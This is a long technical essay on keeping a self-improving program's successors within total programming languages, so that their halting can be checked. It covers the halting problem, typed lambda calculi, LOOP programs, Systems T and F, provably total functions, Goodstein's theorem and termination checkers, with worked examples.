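# Restricting a self-improving program to languages in which every program halts

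## Programs that always halt, and why a self-improver might be kept to them

A self-improver is a program that writes or selects a successor to itself, meaning another program to run in its own place. It has to judge that successor before handing over, because the handover may erase the code that did the judging. Part of the judgement concerns quality: will the successor do the job better? Underneath lies a plainer matter, whether the successor will return an answer at all or run forever on some input. No algorithm settles that for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. One response is to stop considering every program. The self-improver then accepts successors only from a total language, a programming language with a decidable test for what counts as a program, in which every program halts on every input. ("Decidable" means that some algorithm always finishes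 and always gives the right yes or no.)

The most explicit design for a self-improver is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described on paper in *Gödel Machines*. Its software has a problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher generates pairs of a candidate rewriting program and a proof until it finds a proof that running the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Utility here can be the expected sum of future rewards, and the axioms also describe the hardware, the environment and the initial program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the handover as a protocol. An instruction named check() validates the proof, confirms that its deadline is still in the future, sets a switch bit and transfers control to the new program. The new program may then overwrite everything, including the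 proof searcher, except the clock and the input channel.

This design does not limit the language of the successor, but as Schmidhuber concedes, even a Gödel machine with unlimited computing resources must ignore every improvement whose effectiveness it cannot prove. A total language reduces what must be proved for each successor. Once someone has proved that every program in the language halts, the self-improver can establish that a new successor halts just by checking that its text belongs to the language.

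### Functions, code and evaluators

Suppose a program looks for the whole-number square root of x by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until n·n = x. It returns 3 for input 9 but runs forever on input 2. The function it computes is therefore partial, meaning that it gives a result for some inputs and none for others. A total function, such as doubling, gives a result for every input. It can be very hard to tell which kind of function a program computes, even when the program is tiny. For example, one program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether this program halts for every starting number.

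A program's code is also a piece of data, a string of characters that another program can read, copy or change. A self-improver depends on this, since it holds the successor as text before it runs it. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) builds the idea into its axioms, where the set of programs is a subset of the set of data. An evaluator is a program that takes the code of any program p together with an input d and returns what p returns on d. With ⟦p⟧ for the function that p computes, the defining equation is

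⟦univ⟧(p, d) = ⟦p⟧(d).

If a program p runs forever on input d, so does the evaluator when it runs p on d. A universal language can express every computable function, including partial ones, and under the axioms it must contain an evaluator for itself. Ordinary languages such as Python and C are universal if we ignore memory limits.

### The halting problem

The halting problem asks for an algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly reports whether the program will stop. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*, a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gave a proof that fits in a paragraph. Suppose someone has written a function T that accepts any routine R without inputs, always finishes, and returns true if R would halt and false if R would run forever. Now write this routine:

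```
P:  if T[P] is true, go back to P
    otherwise return
```

If T[P] is true, P loops forever, so T was wrong. If T[P] is false, P halts at once, so T was wrong in this case too. Therefore T cannot exist. P can refer to itself because a program in a universal language can obtain its own text and pass it to T. According to the blogger egdaylight, "program" in the letter meant a program in CPL, a predecessor of C, and several people, including H.G. ApSimon, disputed the argument in Volume 8 of the journal.

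A self-improver needs to know more than whether its successor halts, but the other questions about behaviour are also undecidable in general. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) considers a hypothetical judge that decides whether a program returns 0 on every input. Even without knowing whether a program e halts on an input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs e on x, and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input exactly when e halts on x, so the judge would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this undecidability to every property of the computed function that some programs have and others lack.

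*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) states the same result for AI models. The paper assumes a function that can mark any single output as acceptable or not, and asks whether a verifier can decide if a given model produces acceptable outputs on all inputs. For any such verifier, the paper constructs a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verifier approves the model, the model gives an unacceptable output on at least one input; if it disapproves, all the model's outputs are acceptable, so the verifier is wrong either way. Such a model could be among a self-improver's possible successors.

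These proofs rule out only a checker that always finishes and correctly determines, for every program, whether it halts. A checker can still be right about many programs and answer "unknown" for the rest, and some checkers of this kind are useful. The T2 Temporal Prover, for instance, can prove automatically that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

On a real computer, one could in principle find out whether a deterministic program halts by running it and waiting, but this is impractical. Because the computer's memory is finite, the program must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. But a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about three hundred thousand digits. Melo and colleagues add that certifying one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which is itself uncertified.

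### The restriction

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, so it does not rule out algorithms that test what their source text looks like. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* gives the simplest case, which is testing whether the text contains a specified character. To restrict programs to a total language, the designer looks for a feature of the text that an algorithm can test, and proves once that every program with that feature halts.

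Loops offer such a feature. In the FOR language of *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014), the machine sets the number of repetitions when it enters a loop, using the length of a value it has just computed, and the body of the loop cannot change that number. A loop whose body halts must therefore halt too, and the same holds for nested loops. A parser is enough to check whether a program belongs to the language. The square-root search can be written this way if it tries each n from 0 to x and reports "none" when it finds no root. On input 2, it makes three attempts and stops. The rewritten program halts because the programmer supplied a bound, which is not always so easy to find.

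Total languages are also useful for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed a style of functional programming "in which all computations terminate", with a separate type for codata, such as endless streams, so that a program can still handle something infinite a finite part at a time. Turner's later *Total Functional Programming* explains why: people reason algebraically with the equations that make up a functional program, and partial functions damage that reasoning. For example, a function defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 never returns, and if the definition is read as an equation about numbers, subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1. A self-improver that reasons about its successor's equations has the same reason to exclude such definitions.

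### The typed λ-calculus, and a term that reduces forever

Types give a different kind of test, and the smallest setting in which to see it work is the λ-calculus, a notation for functions. The term λx.M is the function that takes x and returns M, and MN applies M to N. Computation uses a single rule, which turns (λx.M)N into M with N in place of x. When the rule no longer applies, the term is in normal form and is the result of the computation. The lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) show that without types the calculus can represent every partial computable function.

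So it has terms that never finish. The standard example is

(λx.xx)(λx.xx).

In the term (λx.xx)(λx.xx), the function on the left applies its argument to itself. The argument is also λx.xx, so substituting it for both x's in xx gives the same term again. No other reduction step is possible, so the reduction never ends.

Simple types rule this out. They consist of basic types such as b, and function types A → B for functions from A to B. A term MN has a type only if M has some type A → B and N has type A, and MN then has type B. In xx, the left x is the function, so it needs a type A → B, and the right x is the argument, so it needs type A. Since a variable has only one type, A would have to equal A → B, but no finite type can equal a longer type that contains it. So λx.xx has no simple type, and neither does any term that contains it. A type checker therefore rejects the looping term without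 running it.

The check is stricter than it needs to be. It rejects even λx.xx, which is already in normal form and so halts on its own.

The types guarantee strong normalization, which means that every sequence of reduction steps from every well-typed term ends. This is stronger than guaranteeing that each term has at least one sequence that ends. For example, the untyped term (λx.λy.x) I Ω, where I is λz.z and Ω is the looping term above, halts only under some reduction orders. The first function discards its second argument, so an implementation that applies it first returns I and stops, but one that tries to evaluate Ω first runs forever. In a strongly normalizing calculus, halting cannot depend on the order of reduction.

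Amadio proves the weaker claim by counting. Each type gets a degree that grows with the nesting of its arrows, and these degrees rank the places in a term where the rule applies. Each step applies the rule at a place of the highest degree that has no other place of that degree inside it. This removes the place, and any places the step creates or copies have a lower degree. Each step therefore lowers either the highest degree or the number of places that have it, which cannot continue forever. For strong normalization, the proof interprets each type as a set of terms that always finish. A term belongs to the set for A → B if applying it to any member of the set for A gives a member of the set for B. The proof then shows that every typable term belongs to the set for its type, and so always finishes.

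The halting guarantee is specific to these typing rules, and a small extension can break it. One of Amadio's exercises adds a type t that satisfies t = t → b. A variable x of type t can then be applied to itself, so xx has type b and λx.xx has type t → b, which is t again. This makes the looping term (λx.xx)(λx.xx) well typed, with type b. Anyone who extends a total language therefore has to prove again that every program halts.

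### Three collections that are easy to confuse

Proposals to "use only programs that halt" can mean different things. The broadest reading allows all total computable functions, meaning those computed by programs that halt on every input. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes such a function, and this problem is harder than the halting problem. If a program halts on a particular input, running it will eventually confirm that, but no procedure can confirm totality for every total program, since totality is a claim about infinitely many inputs. No language can contain only always-halting programs and still express every total computable function, because from any computable list of such programs one can compute a total function that none of them computes.

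A total language contains only some of the programs that always halt, but a test can determine whether a program belongs to it. The test examines a program's text, while totality is a property of the function the program computes, and many programs can compute the same function. A program that counts down to zero in an unrestricted loop and then returns 0 computes the same function as one that returns 0 immediately, but a test that allows only FOR loops accepts only the second. A successor that the test rejects may therefore still halt, and the test may accept another program that computes the same function.

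In a still narrower class of programs, questions about behaviour are decidable as well. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network with a fixed number of layers and an input of exactly L bits. It always halts, and one can run it on all 2^L inputs and inspect each output. That takes about a million runs for 20 bits and about 18 billion billion for 64 bits, so they call the problem decidable but intractable, and point to methods that examine regions of inputs together.

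They also say that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable for autonomous systems generally. That is true when there are finitely many possible inputs. It is false for a total language whose programs accept inputs of any length. A program in such a language can take a number n as input, run any other program for n steps, and report whether it stopped. Deciding whether it reports a stop for some n is the halting problem. If a successor is guaranteed to halt, one can find out what it does on a given input by running it. Guaranteed halting also allows the filter that Melo and colleagues suggest, in which the system tests each output as it appears and replaces a bad one with a safe default. Neither method determines in advance how the successor will behave on every input.

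### The order of the decisions

A designer first chooses a class of programs, which determines the functions a successor can compute and how its halting is proved. Bounded loops and simple types are two starting points, and richer languages can express more functions. The designer then needs a test of whether a program belongs to the class. This test must finish on every text the self-improver might produce, including texts outside the class.

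The designer then has to arrange for the accepted successor to run, and the way it is run can remove the guarantee that it halts. As Melo and colleagues point out, a large language model that stops after a fixed number of steps halts, but the same model may not halt inside an agent's open-ended loop. The designer also has to judge the successor's behaviour, since a program that returns 0 for every input belongs to almost any total language and is useless for almost any purpose. Finally, the restricted language cannot express some functions, and it makes some programs longer or slower. If these drawbacks are serious enough, the designer has to reconsider the choice of class.

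## Choosing the class: bounded loops, higher-order recursion and polymorphic types

A designer can choose from a series of total languages, each of which computes every function that the previous one does and some more. The weakest are languages with bounded loops. System T is stronger because its loops can build up functions as well as numbers, and System F is stronger still because its programs can take types as arguments. F-omega and the type theories of the proof assistants Rocq and Lean are stronger than System F. For each language, we can name a total computable function that it cannot compute. The choice of language also determines how much mathematics one has to accept to believe that every successor halts.

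### Bounded loops

The LOOP language, which Meyer and Ritchie (1967) described in *The complexity of loop programs*, has five instructions. They act on registers, each of which holds a non-negative whole number of any size. X = Y copies the number in Y into X, X = X + 1 adds one to X, and X = 0 sets X to zero. LOOP X and END work as a pair, like brackets. When the machine reaches LOOP X, it reads the number in X and then carries out the instructions between LOOP X and END that many times, even if those instructions change X along the way. For example, this program doubles X:

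```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

If X starts at 3, the machine makes three passes and leaves 6. It reads X only once, so every LOOP program halts, by the same argument as for the FOR language. If it read X again before each pass, this program would run forever.

The functions that LOOP programs compute are exactly the primitive recursive functions, as Meyer and Ritchie state. These are the functions one can build from simple starting functions, such as adding one, by substituting functions into each other and by primitive recursion:

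f(x, 0) = g(x)
f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

Here g and h are functions already built. Multiplication has this form, with x·0 = 0 and x·(y + 1) = x·y + x. A LOOP program evaluates such a definition by computing g(x) and then applying h inside a loop that runs y times. Exponentiation and the function that returns the x-th prime are also primitive recursive, and so is almost any function on whole numbers that a programmer is likely to think of.

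### Nesting depth and running time

Meyer and Ritchie write Lₙ for the class of programs whose loops are nested at most n deep. The doubling program is in L₁. Their program for subtraction is in L₂:

```
LOOP Y
  A = 0
  LOOP X
    X = A
    A = A + 1
  END
END
```

Each pass of the outer loop lowers X by one, because the inner loop copies A into X just before it adds one to A. If X is already 0, the machine skips the inner loop and X stays at 0. The program therefore leaves x − y in X, or 0 if y is larger than x.

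Suppose X and Y both start at 2. Meyer and Ritchie measure running time by counting the instructions the machine executes, leaving out LOOP and END. On the first outer pass, the machine sets A to 0, which counts as one instruction. X holds 2, so the inner loop runs twice. It sets X to 0 and A to 1, then X to 1 and A to 2, which adds four more. On the second outer pass, the machine sets A to 0 again. X now holds 1, so the inner loop runs once and sets X to 0 and A to 1. The total is 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 8, and X holds 0, the right answer.

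Meyer and Ritchie's Bounding Theorem gives a limit on running time that one can read off the program's text. It uses a sequence of functions. The first, f₀(x), is x + 1 when x is 0 or 1, and x + 2 when x is larger. To compute fₙ₊₁(x), start from 1 and apply fₙ to it x times. This gives

f₁(x) = 2x for x > 0
f₂(x) = 2^x
f₃(x) = a tower of x twos, so that f₃(4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536.

By the theorem, a program in Lₙ with k instructions has a running time of at most the number we get by applying fₙ k times to the largest input.

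The subtraction program has seven instructions, counting LOOP and END, and depth 2, so for inputs of 2 the limit on its running time is f₂ applied seven times to 2. The first three applications give 4, 16 and 65,536. The fourth gives 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits, and the seventh gives an exponential tower of eight twos. The program actually executes 8 instructions on these inputs, and n² + 2n instructions when X and Y both start at n.

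The limit is this loose because it has to hold for every seven-instruction program of depth 2. One can often find a tighter limit for a particular program by hand, but Meyer and Ritchie prove that no algorithm can always detect when a program of depth 3 or more is much faster than its depth suggests.

Restricting the nesting depth does not help much either. L₂ programs compute the elementary functions, which include 2^x, 2^(2^x) and every taller tower of fixed height. A self-improver that accepts only programs of depth 2 could still accept a successor that would not finish in anyone's lifetime. Meyer and Ritchie say that a program which really needs a bound as large as f₇ "might just as well contain an infinite loop".

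### Ackermann's function

In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann found a computable function that is not primitive recursive. The most convenient version here is A(n, x) = fₙ(x), where n is now an input. It is total because each fₙ applies the previous function only a finite number of times. A(x, x) is 1, 2, 4 and 16 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a tower of 65,536 twos for x = 4.

No LOOP program computes this function, because A(x, x) eventually exceeds the result of every LOOP program. The argument goes as follows:

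1. One instruction can raise the largest number in the registers by at most one. A program's result is therefore at most its largest input plus its running time.
2. By the Bounding Theorem, the result of a program with depth n (at least 1) and k instructions is then at most fₙ applied k + 1 times to the largest input.
3. For large enough x, fₙ₊₁(x) is bigger than fₙ applied any fixed number of times to x, because fₙ₊₁ applies fₙ more often as x grows.
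4. Once x is at least n + 1, A(x, x) = fₓ(x) is at least fₙ₊₁(x), so for large enough x it exceeds the program's result.

The same obstacle appears when a programmer tries to write one LOOP program that computes fₙ for every n. Computing fₙ takes about n nested loops, but the program's text fixes the nesting depth before n is chosen. A single unbounded loop that keeps a list of pending calls could handle every n. Bounding that loop would require computing the number of repetitions in advance, and that number grows too fast with n for any LOOP program to compute.

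We could add an instruction, LOOP2 X, that acts like x nested copies of LOOP X. The extended language would still be total and could compute Ackermann's function, but we could use the same method to construct a function that grows faster than any it can compute. System T can compute everything that extensions of this kind can, and more.

### System T

Gödel introduced System T for his work on the foundations of arithmetic. It is the simply typed λ-calculus with a type Int of whole numbers, the constant 0, a successor operation S that adds one, and a recursor R that acts as a bounded loop:

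R u v 0 = u
R u v (n + 1) = v (R u v n) n

The loop starts with the value u and applies v to it n times, also passing v the counter each time. If u is a number, this is ordinary primitive recursion. For example, x + y is R x (λz.λi. S z) y, which starts with x and adds 1 to it y times.

The value that the loop carries can have any type, including Int → Int, so a loop can start with one function and turn it into another on each pass. Ackermann's function then takes two lines:

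it = λf.λx. R 1 (λz.λi. f z) x
A = λn. R f₀ (λg.λi. it g) n

The term `it f x` starts from 1 and applies `f` `x` times, which is how Meyer and Ritchie get fₙ₊₁ from fₙ. The loop in the second line starts with the function f₀, replaces the current function `g` with `it g` on each of its n passes, and ends with fₙ. For example, `A 2 2` = f₂(2) = f₁(f₁(1)) = f₁(2) = 4. *Proofs and Types*, a textbook by Jean-Yves Girard, the logician who invented System F, gives essentially this definition.

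Every recursor still runs a number of times fixed at the start, and System T remains strongly normalizing. The proof for simple types, which assigns each type a set of terms that always finish, extends to the recursor.

### Provably total functions

Logicians describe what System T and the stronger languages compute by asking which axioms one needs to prove that a program halts. A function is provably total in a theory (a set of axioms with rules of proof) if some program e computes it and the theory has a proof of

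for every n there is a p such that p records a complete, halting run of e on input n.

A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that at least one program for the function always halts. Consider a program that takes n, checks the first n possible proofs in some consistent theory, runs forever if one of them proves 0 = 1, and otherwise returns 0. Because the theory is consistent, the program always returns 0. But if the theory includes ordinary arithmetic, it can't prove that the program always halts, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The constant function 0 is still provably total, because another program returns 0 immediately.

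For LOOP, the matching theory is IΣ₁. It has the usual axioms for addition and multiplication but allows induction only on Σ₁ statements, which have the form "there is a number with property P", where a bounded search can check P. According to *The provably total recursive functions and the MRDP theorem in Basic Arithmetic* (2020), the functions with a Σ₁ definition that are provably total in IΣ₁ are exactly the primitive recursive ones.

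Proving that Ackermann's function is total requires more induction than IΣ₁ provides. The proof shows by induction on n that for every x there is a y with fₙ(x) = y, and the induction axiom of IΣ₁ does not cover this statement because it begins with "for every x". The proof has the same structure as the program in System T, because each step of the induction establishes a fact about the whole function fₙ, just as each pass of the loop produces a whole function.

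Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, allows induction on every statement one can write with "for every number" and "there is a number". System T computes exactly the functions that are provably total in Peano arithmetic, meaning those with a program that can be proved there to halt on every input. *Proofs and Types* explains why every function computed in System T is provably total. A term of System T contains only finitely many types, so its halting proof uses only finitely many of the sets of terms described above, and Peano arithmetic can express each of them. Conversely, one can turn a proof in Peano arithmetic that a program halts on every input into a term of System T that computes the same function.

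A self-improver that accepts only constructive halting proofs loses none of the functions that Peano arithmetic can prove total. By Kreisel's theorem, which Sorensen and Urzyczyn present in *Lectures on the Curry-Howard Isomorphism*, Peano arithmetic and its constructive version, Heyting arithmetic, have the same provably total functions.

### Goodstein's function

A natural function just outside System T comes from a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. The theorem concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written as sums of powers of 2, and so on. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts one. The next step writes the result in the same way with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts one, and later steps continue the pattern. The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting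 from 4, which is 2^2, continues with 3^3 − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83.

Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, although the one that starts from 4 has 3·2^402,653,211 − 2 terms, a number with about 121 million digits. Goodstein's function takes a starting number and returns the length of its sequence. A program can compute it by generating the sequence and counting the terms.

The proof that each sequence ends uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past the finite ones. The first infinite ordinal is ω, then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. If we replace the base in each term by ω, the first terms of the sequence from 4 become

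- 4: ω^ω
- 26: ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2
- 41: ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1
- 60: ω²·2 + ω·2
- 83: ω²·2 + ω + 5

Raising the base does not change the ordinal, because ω replaces the base whatever its value, and subtracting one makes the ordinal smaller. A strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals cannot go on forever, so the numbers must eventually reach 0.

All these ordinals are below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. As *Ackermann and Goodstein go functorial* (2020) recounts, Gerhard Gentzen had already shown that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the principle of induction up to ε₀. Kirby and Paris later showed that it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem in the form given here. (Goodstein's original theorem was more general and let the base rise by more than one at a time, as *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) points out.)

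Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any program for Goodstein's function halts, however clever the program, because the function grows too fast. Meyer and Ritchie's sequence continues past the finite numbers. Its next function, f_ω(x) = fₓ(x), is Ackermann's function with both inputs equal, f_(ω+1) iterates f_ω, and so on for every ordinal below ε₀. *Taking a Detour to Zero* (2016) explains that each function definable in Peano arithmetic grows more slowly than some function in such a sequence. Goodstein's function eventually exceeds every function in the sequence, so System T cannot compute it. *On the definability of functionals in Gödel's theory T* (Szudzik, 2010) also describes System T's number functions as exactly those definable by recursion along ordinals below ε₀.

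### System F

In System F, a program can take a type as an argument. The term ΛX.λx.x takes a type X and returns the identity function on X. Its type is ΠX. X → X, meaning "for every type X, a function from X to X". A programmer can use this, for example, to write one length function that works on lists with elements of any type.

System F does not need built-in numbers. Its type of whole numbers is

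Int = ΠX. X → (X → X) → X.

In System F, the number 3 is the term ΛX.λx.λy. y(y(y x)), which takes a starting value x and a function y and applies y three times. A number is therefore a bounded loop. In *Expressiveness of System F*, Saurin (2024) builds the recursor of System T from such a loop by having it carry a pair of the result so far and the counter. System F can therefore compute everything System T can.

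The extra strength comes from allowing X to stand for any type, including the type that contains it. For example, the term λx.xx, which applies its argument to itself, has no simple type, but in System F we can give x the type ΠX. X → X, set X to that same type, and apply x to x. The looping term (λx.xx)(λx.xx) still has no type, since every well-typed term of System F is strongly normalizing. If we allow only certain simple types in place of X, the language is again limited to the functions provably total in Peano arithmetic.

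The halting proof also has to deal with this circularity. As before, it assigns each type a set of terms that always finish. For a type such as ΠX. X → X, it has to cover every set that X could stand for, which requires statements about all sets of terms. Terms can be encoded as numbers, but Peano arithmetic has no statements of the form "for every set of numbers". Second-order arithmetic adds them, along with an axiom scheme under which every property one can state defines a set. Girard proved that System F computes exactly the functions that are provably total in second-order arithmetic, which include Goodstein's function. Saurin gives a proof of both directions.

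Second-order arithmetic can prove that each individual System F program halts, but it cannot prove the general statement that all of them do. *An interpretation of system F through bar recursion* (2018) traces this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and the same is true of Peano arithmetic and System T. A self-improver that reasons in second-order arithmetic therefore cannot derive the general claim that makes checking a successor so easy. The designer can add the claim as an axiom, or the self-improver can use each successor's types to construct a separate proof that it halts.

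Two languages that draw on the same theory can also differ in how their programs work. The bar recursion paper describes a second way to get programs from proofs in second-order arithmetic, using simple types and a special recursion operator instead of types as arguments. These programs run very differently from those of System F.

Functions like Goodstein's also exist for theories stronger than Peano arithmetic. *Fast Goodstein Walks* (2021) describes versions that write numbers with the Ackermann function instead of powers, and *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) gives one for the theory ID₂. These theories are still much weaker than full second-order arithmetic. The usual example of a function that System F cannot express is an evaluator for the System F programs that take a number and return a number.

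### F-omega and dependent types

F-omega adds functions from types to types, such as List, which takes a type A and returns the type of lists of A. A program can take List itself as an argument, so one function can work for lists, trees and other containers. Girard's 1972 thesis, which introduced both System F and F-omega, matches F-omega with higher-order arithmetic, which also has sets of sets of numbers, sets of those, and so on.

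Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are proof assistants, programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them. Both use dependent types, which are types that can refer to values. A dependent type can describe lists of exactly n numbers, or functions that take a list and return a sorted list together with a proof that it is sorted. With such a type, checking that a successor belongs to the language also establishes part of what it does.

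These theories are roughly as strong as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Carneiro's *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019) shows that Lean, with its usual axioms, is free of contradiction exactly when standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added is also free of contradiction. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) relates a theory close to Rocq's to set theory in a similar way. Both results compare whole theories, so they give less information about exactly which functions can be computed than the results for System T and System F do.

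A designer cannot accept everything that Lean accepts, because Lean lets a programmer mark a function as partial, and such a function may run forever. In addition, Abel and Coquand found in 2020 that a type theory with Lean's treatment of proofs has well-typed terms that can be reduced forever, so Lean's type checker does not guarantee strong normalization.

### Which language to choose

| Language | Functions it computes | A function it cannot compute | Source for the correspondence |
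|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Primitive recursive functions, which are those provably total in IΣ₁ | Ackermann's function | Meyer and Ritchie; *The provably total recursive functions and the MRDP theorem in Basic Arithmetic* |
| System T | Those provably total in Peano arithmetic | Goodstein's function | *Proofs and Types*; Szudzik |
| System F | Those provably total in second-order arithmetic | The evaluator for System F | Saurin |
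| F-omega | Those provably total in higher-order arithmetic | The evaluator for F-omega | Girard's thesis |
| Total parts of Rocq and Lean | More than F-omega; strength close to set theory | Their own evaluators | Werner; Carneiro |

The best reason to choose a language low in the table is that there is less to get wrong. The halting proof for LOOP takes a few sentences, and a short parser can check whether a program belongs to the language. Designers of stronger systems have made mistakes. In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed his first type theory, which had a type of all types that included itself. Girard showed that this leads to a contradiction, and in such a system a well-typed program can run forever. People have studied System T and System F for decades, so the risk is mostly in new languages and extensions.

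Running time is a poor reason to prefer LOOP. The bound on a LOOP program's running time is far too large to be useful, and a successor written in LOOP can run past any deadline, as can one written in System F. If the successor has to answer within a certain time, the designer needs a step limit with either language.

People usually choose a stronger language because it makes programs easier to write. *Proofs and Types* remarks that the functions of System T already go far beyond what a computer can feasibly calculate, and that the aim of stronger systems is to offer more algorithms for simple functions. A programmer who wants lists, trees and reusable code will find LOOP very awkward, even if they never need a function that is not primitive recursive. A successor that has to run arbitrary programs from one of these languages also needs a stronger language, because it has to contain an evaluator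 for those programs.

Checking proofs does not require a strong language. A proof is a finite list of lines, and a checker compares each line with the axioms and the earlier lines. A LOOP program can do this, even when the proof uses the axioms of set theory.

I would therefore start by listing the programs that successors will have to contain, then choose the weakest language in which someone can write them without awkward workarounds. A language with bounded loops may well be enough for a controller or a filter with simple numerical inputs. System F or F-omega is a more realistic choice for successors that manipulate other programs and structured data. Dependent types are worth their extra complexity if the self-improver will demand a proof of what each successor does, because they allow the program and the proof to be written in the same language.

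## Testing whether a program belongs to the class

A parser can recognise a LOOP program because the language offers only one way to repeat anything. Most programmers would rather define their own data types and write functions that call themselves. In a language that allows this, a grammatically correct program may never halt, so the language needs a termination checker, an algorithm that accepts only programs it can show to halt. Every such checker also rejects some programs that do halt, and designers choose between checkers largely by which of these programs they reject.

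### Turner's rules for finite data

In total functional programming, a compiler takes an ordinary functional language and enforces three extra rules. Turner wanted a language simple enough for first-year students, so the compiler had to be able to check the rules from the program's text, without asking for proofs. Data types in the language look like this:

```
data Nat    = Zero | Suc Nat
data List a = Nil | Cons a (List a)
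```

A whole number is either Zero or the successor (Suc) of another number, so 3 is Suc (Suc (Suc Zero)). A list is either empty (Nil) or an element followed by a shorter list (Cons). Zero, Suc, Nil and Cons are constructors, and a function has an equation for each constructor its argument may start with.

One rule is that every case analysis must be complete. If a function on lists has no equation for Nil, it fails with an error when it is given an empty list. The usual function for taking the first element of a list has this gap. Turner suggests giving it a second argument to return when the list is empty, or changing its result type to allow for "no element". Built-in operations must also cover every case, so he sets 0/0 to 0. This keeps division total, but a successor that divides zero by zero by mistake will continue running with a meaningless number. A designer may prefer a division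 that returns "none", which forces the program to handle that case.

Another rule restricts recursion. A function may call itself only on a part of its argument that it got by taking the argument apart:

```
length Nil           = 0
length (Cons a rest) = 1 + length rest
```

The call is on `rest`, which is a part of the list `Cons a rest`. A finite list has finitely many such parts, so the calls must end. Without this rule, a programmer could again write f(n) = f(n) + 1. The rule also covers functions with several arguments, such as this common variant of Ackermann's function:

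```
ack 0       y       = Suc y
ack (Suc x) 0       = ack x 1
ack (Suc x) (Suc y) = ack x (ack (Suc x) y)
```

Each call either lowers the first argument or keeps it the same and lowers the second. The second argument can become much larger when the first falls, but the first can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls the second can only decrease.

The remaining rule concerns types. A type may not appear to the left of an arrow in its own definition, which rules out this one:

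```
data Silly = Very (Silly -> Nat)

bad (Very f) = f (Very f)
foo = bad (Very bad)
```

The function `bad` covers every case, since Silly has only one constructor, and it does not call itself, so a checker that looked only at recursive calls would accept it. But `foo`, which is `bad (Very bad)`, never halts. Matching `Very bad` against `Very f` makes f equal to `bad`, so the result is `bad (Very bad)` again. This is possible because a value of type Silly contains a function that accepts values of type Silly, so the function can receive itself as an argument. The loop is the same as (λx.xx)(λx.xx), with a constructor added.

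Telford and Turner (2000), in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, also require every data type to have a constructor that does not refer back to the type. The blog post *Strong functional programming* (2012) accidentally breaks this rule by defining a non-empty list as an element followed by another non-empty list. A reader points out that no finite list fits the definition. The mistake does not cause a loop, but it makes the type useless as finite data.

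### Rewriting programs to fit the rules

These rules leave a programmer with every function of System T, and somewhat more, because data structures can contain functions. The practical trouble is with algorithms. A fast way to compute xⁿ is to halve n at each step:

```
pow x n = 1,                   if n == 0
        = x * pow (x*x) (n/2), if n is odd
        = pow (x*x) (n/2),     otherwise
```

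For n = 13 this takes four recursive calls, with n equal to 6, 3, 1 and 0, while the obvious method needs thirteen. The checker rejects it because n/2 is the result of a division and not a part of n. Turner solves this with a built-in function that returns the binary digits of n as a list, last digit first. For 13 the list is 1, 0, 1, 1. Each recursive call is on the rest of the list, and the program does the same multiplications as before.

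Quicksort also fails the check, but each version of it has a tree-based counterpart that passes and makes exactly the same comparisons. Turner estimated in 1995, from his experience as a programmer and not from a count, that around 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit the rules. He conjectured that programmers could rewrite all the others without loss of speed by introducing an intermediate data structure.

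### The greatest common divisor

The example that Turner found hard to express naturally was Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. The programming-language researcher Robert Harper uses a version based on subtraction in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014):

```
gcd(m, 0) = m
gcd(0, m) = m
gcd(m, n) = gcd(m - n, n)   if m > n
gcd(m, n) = gcd(m, n - m)   if m < n
```

These equations have no case for two equal positive numbers. For example, gcd(6, 4) leads to gcd(2, 4) and then to gcd(2, 2), where no equation applies. Every pair of positive inputs eventually reaches two equal numbers, because subtracting the smaller number from the larger never gives 0. A check for complete case analysis would have found the missing case. Altenkirch's version in *Generalized general recursion* includes it but has the two subtractions the wrong way round. With subtraction that stops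 at 0, his version runs forever on 2 and 4.

With the equation gcd(m, m) = m added, Harper's program is correct and always halts. A structural check still rejects it, because m − n is the result of a function and the check has no rule that subtraction makes a number smaller.

The proof that gcd halts shows that each recursive call lowers the sum of the arguments. If m > n and n is not 0, the sum after the call is (m − n) + n = m, which is less than m + n. The other call lowers the sum to n in the same way. For gcd(6, 4), the sums are 10, 6 and 4. A whole number cannot decrease forever, so the calls end, and there are at most m + n of them. Subtracting 0 would repeat the same call, so separate equations handle the case of 0.

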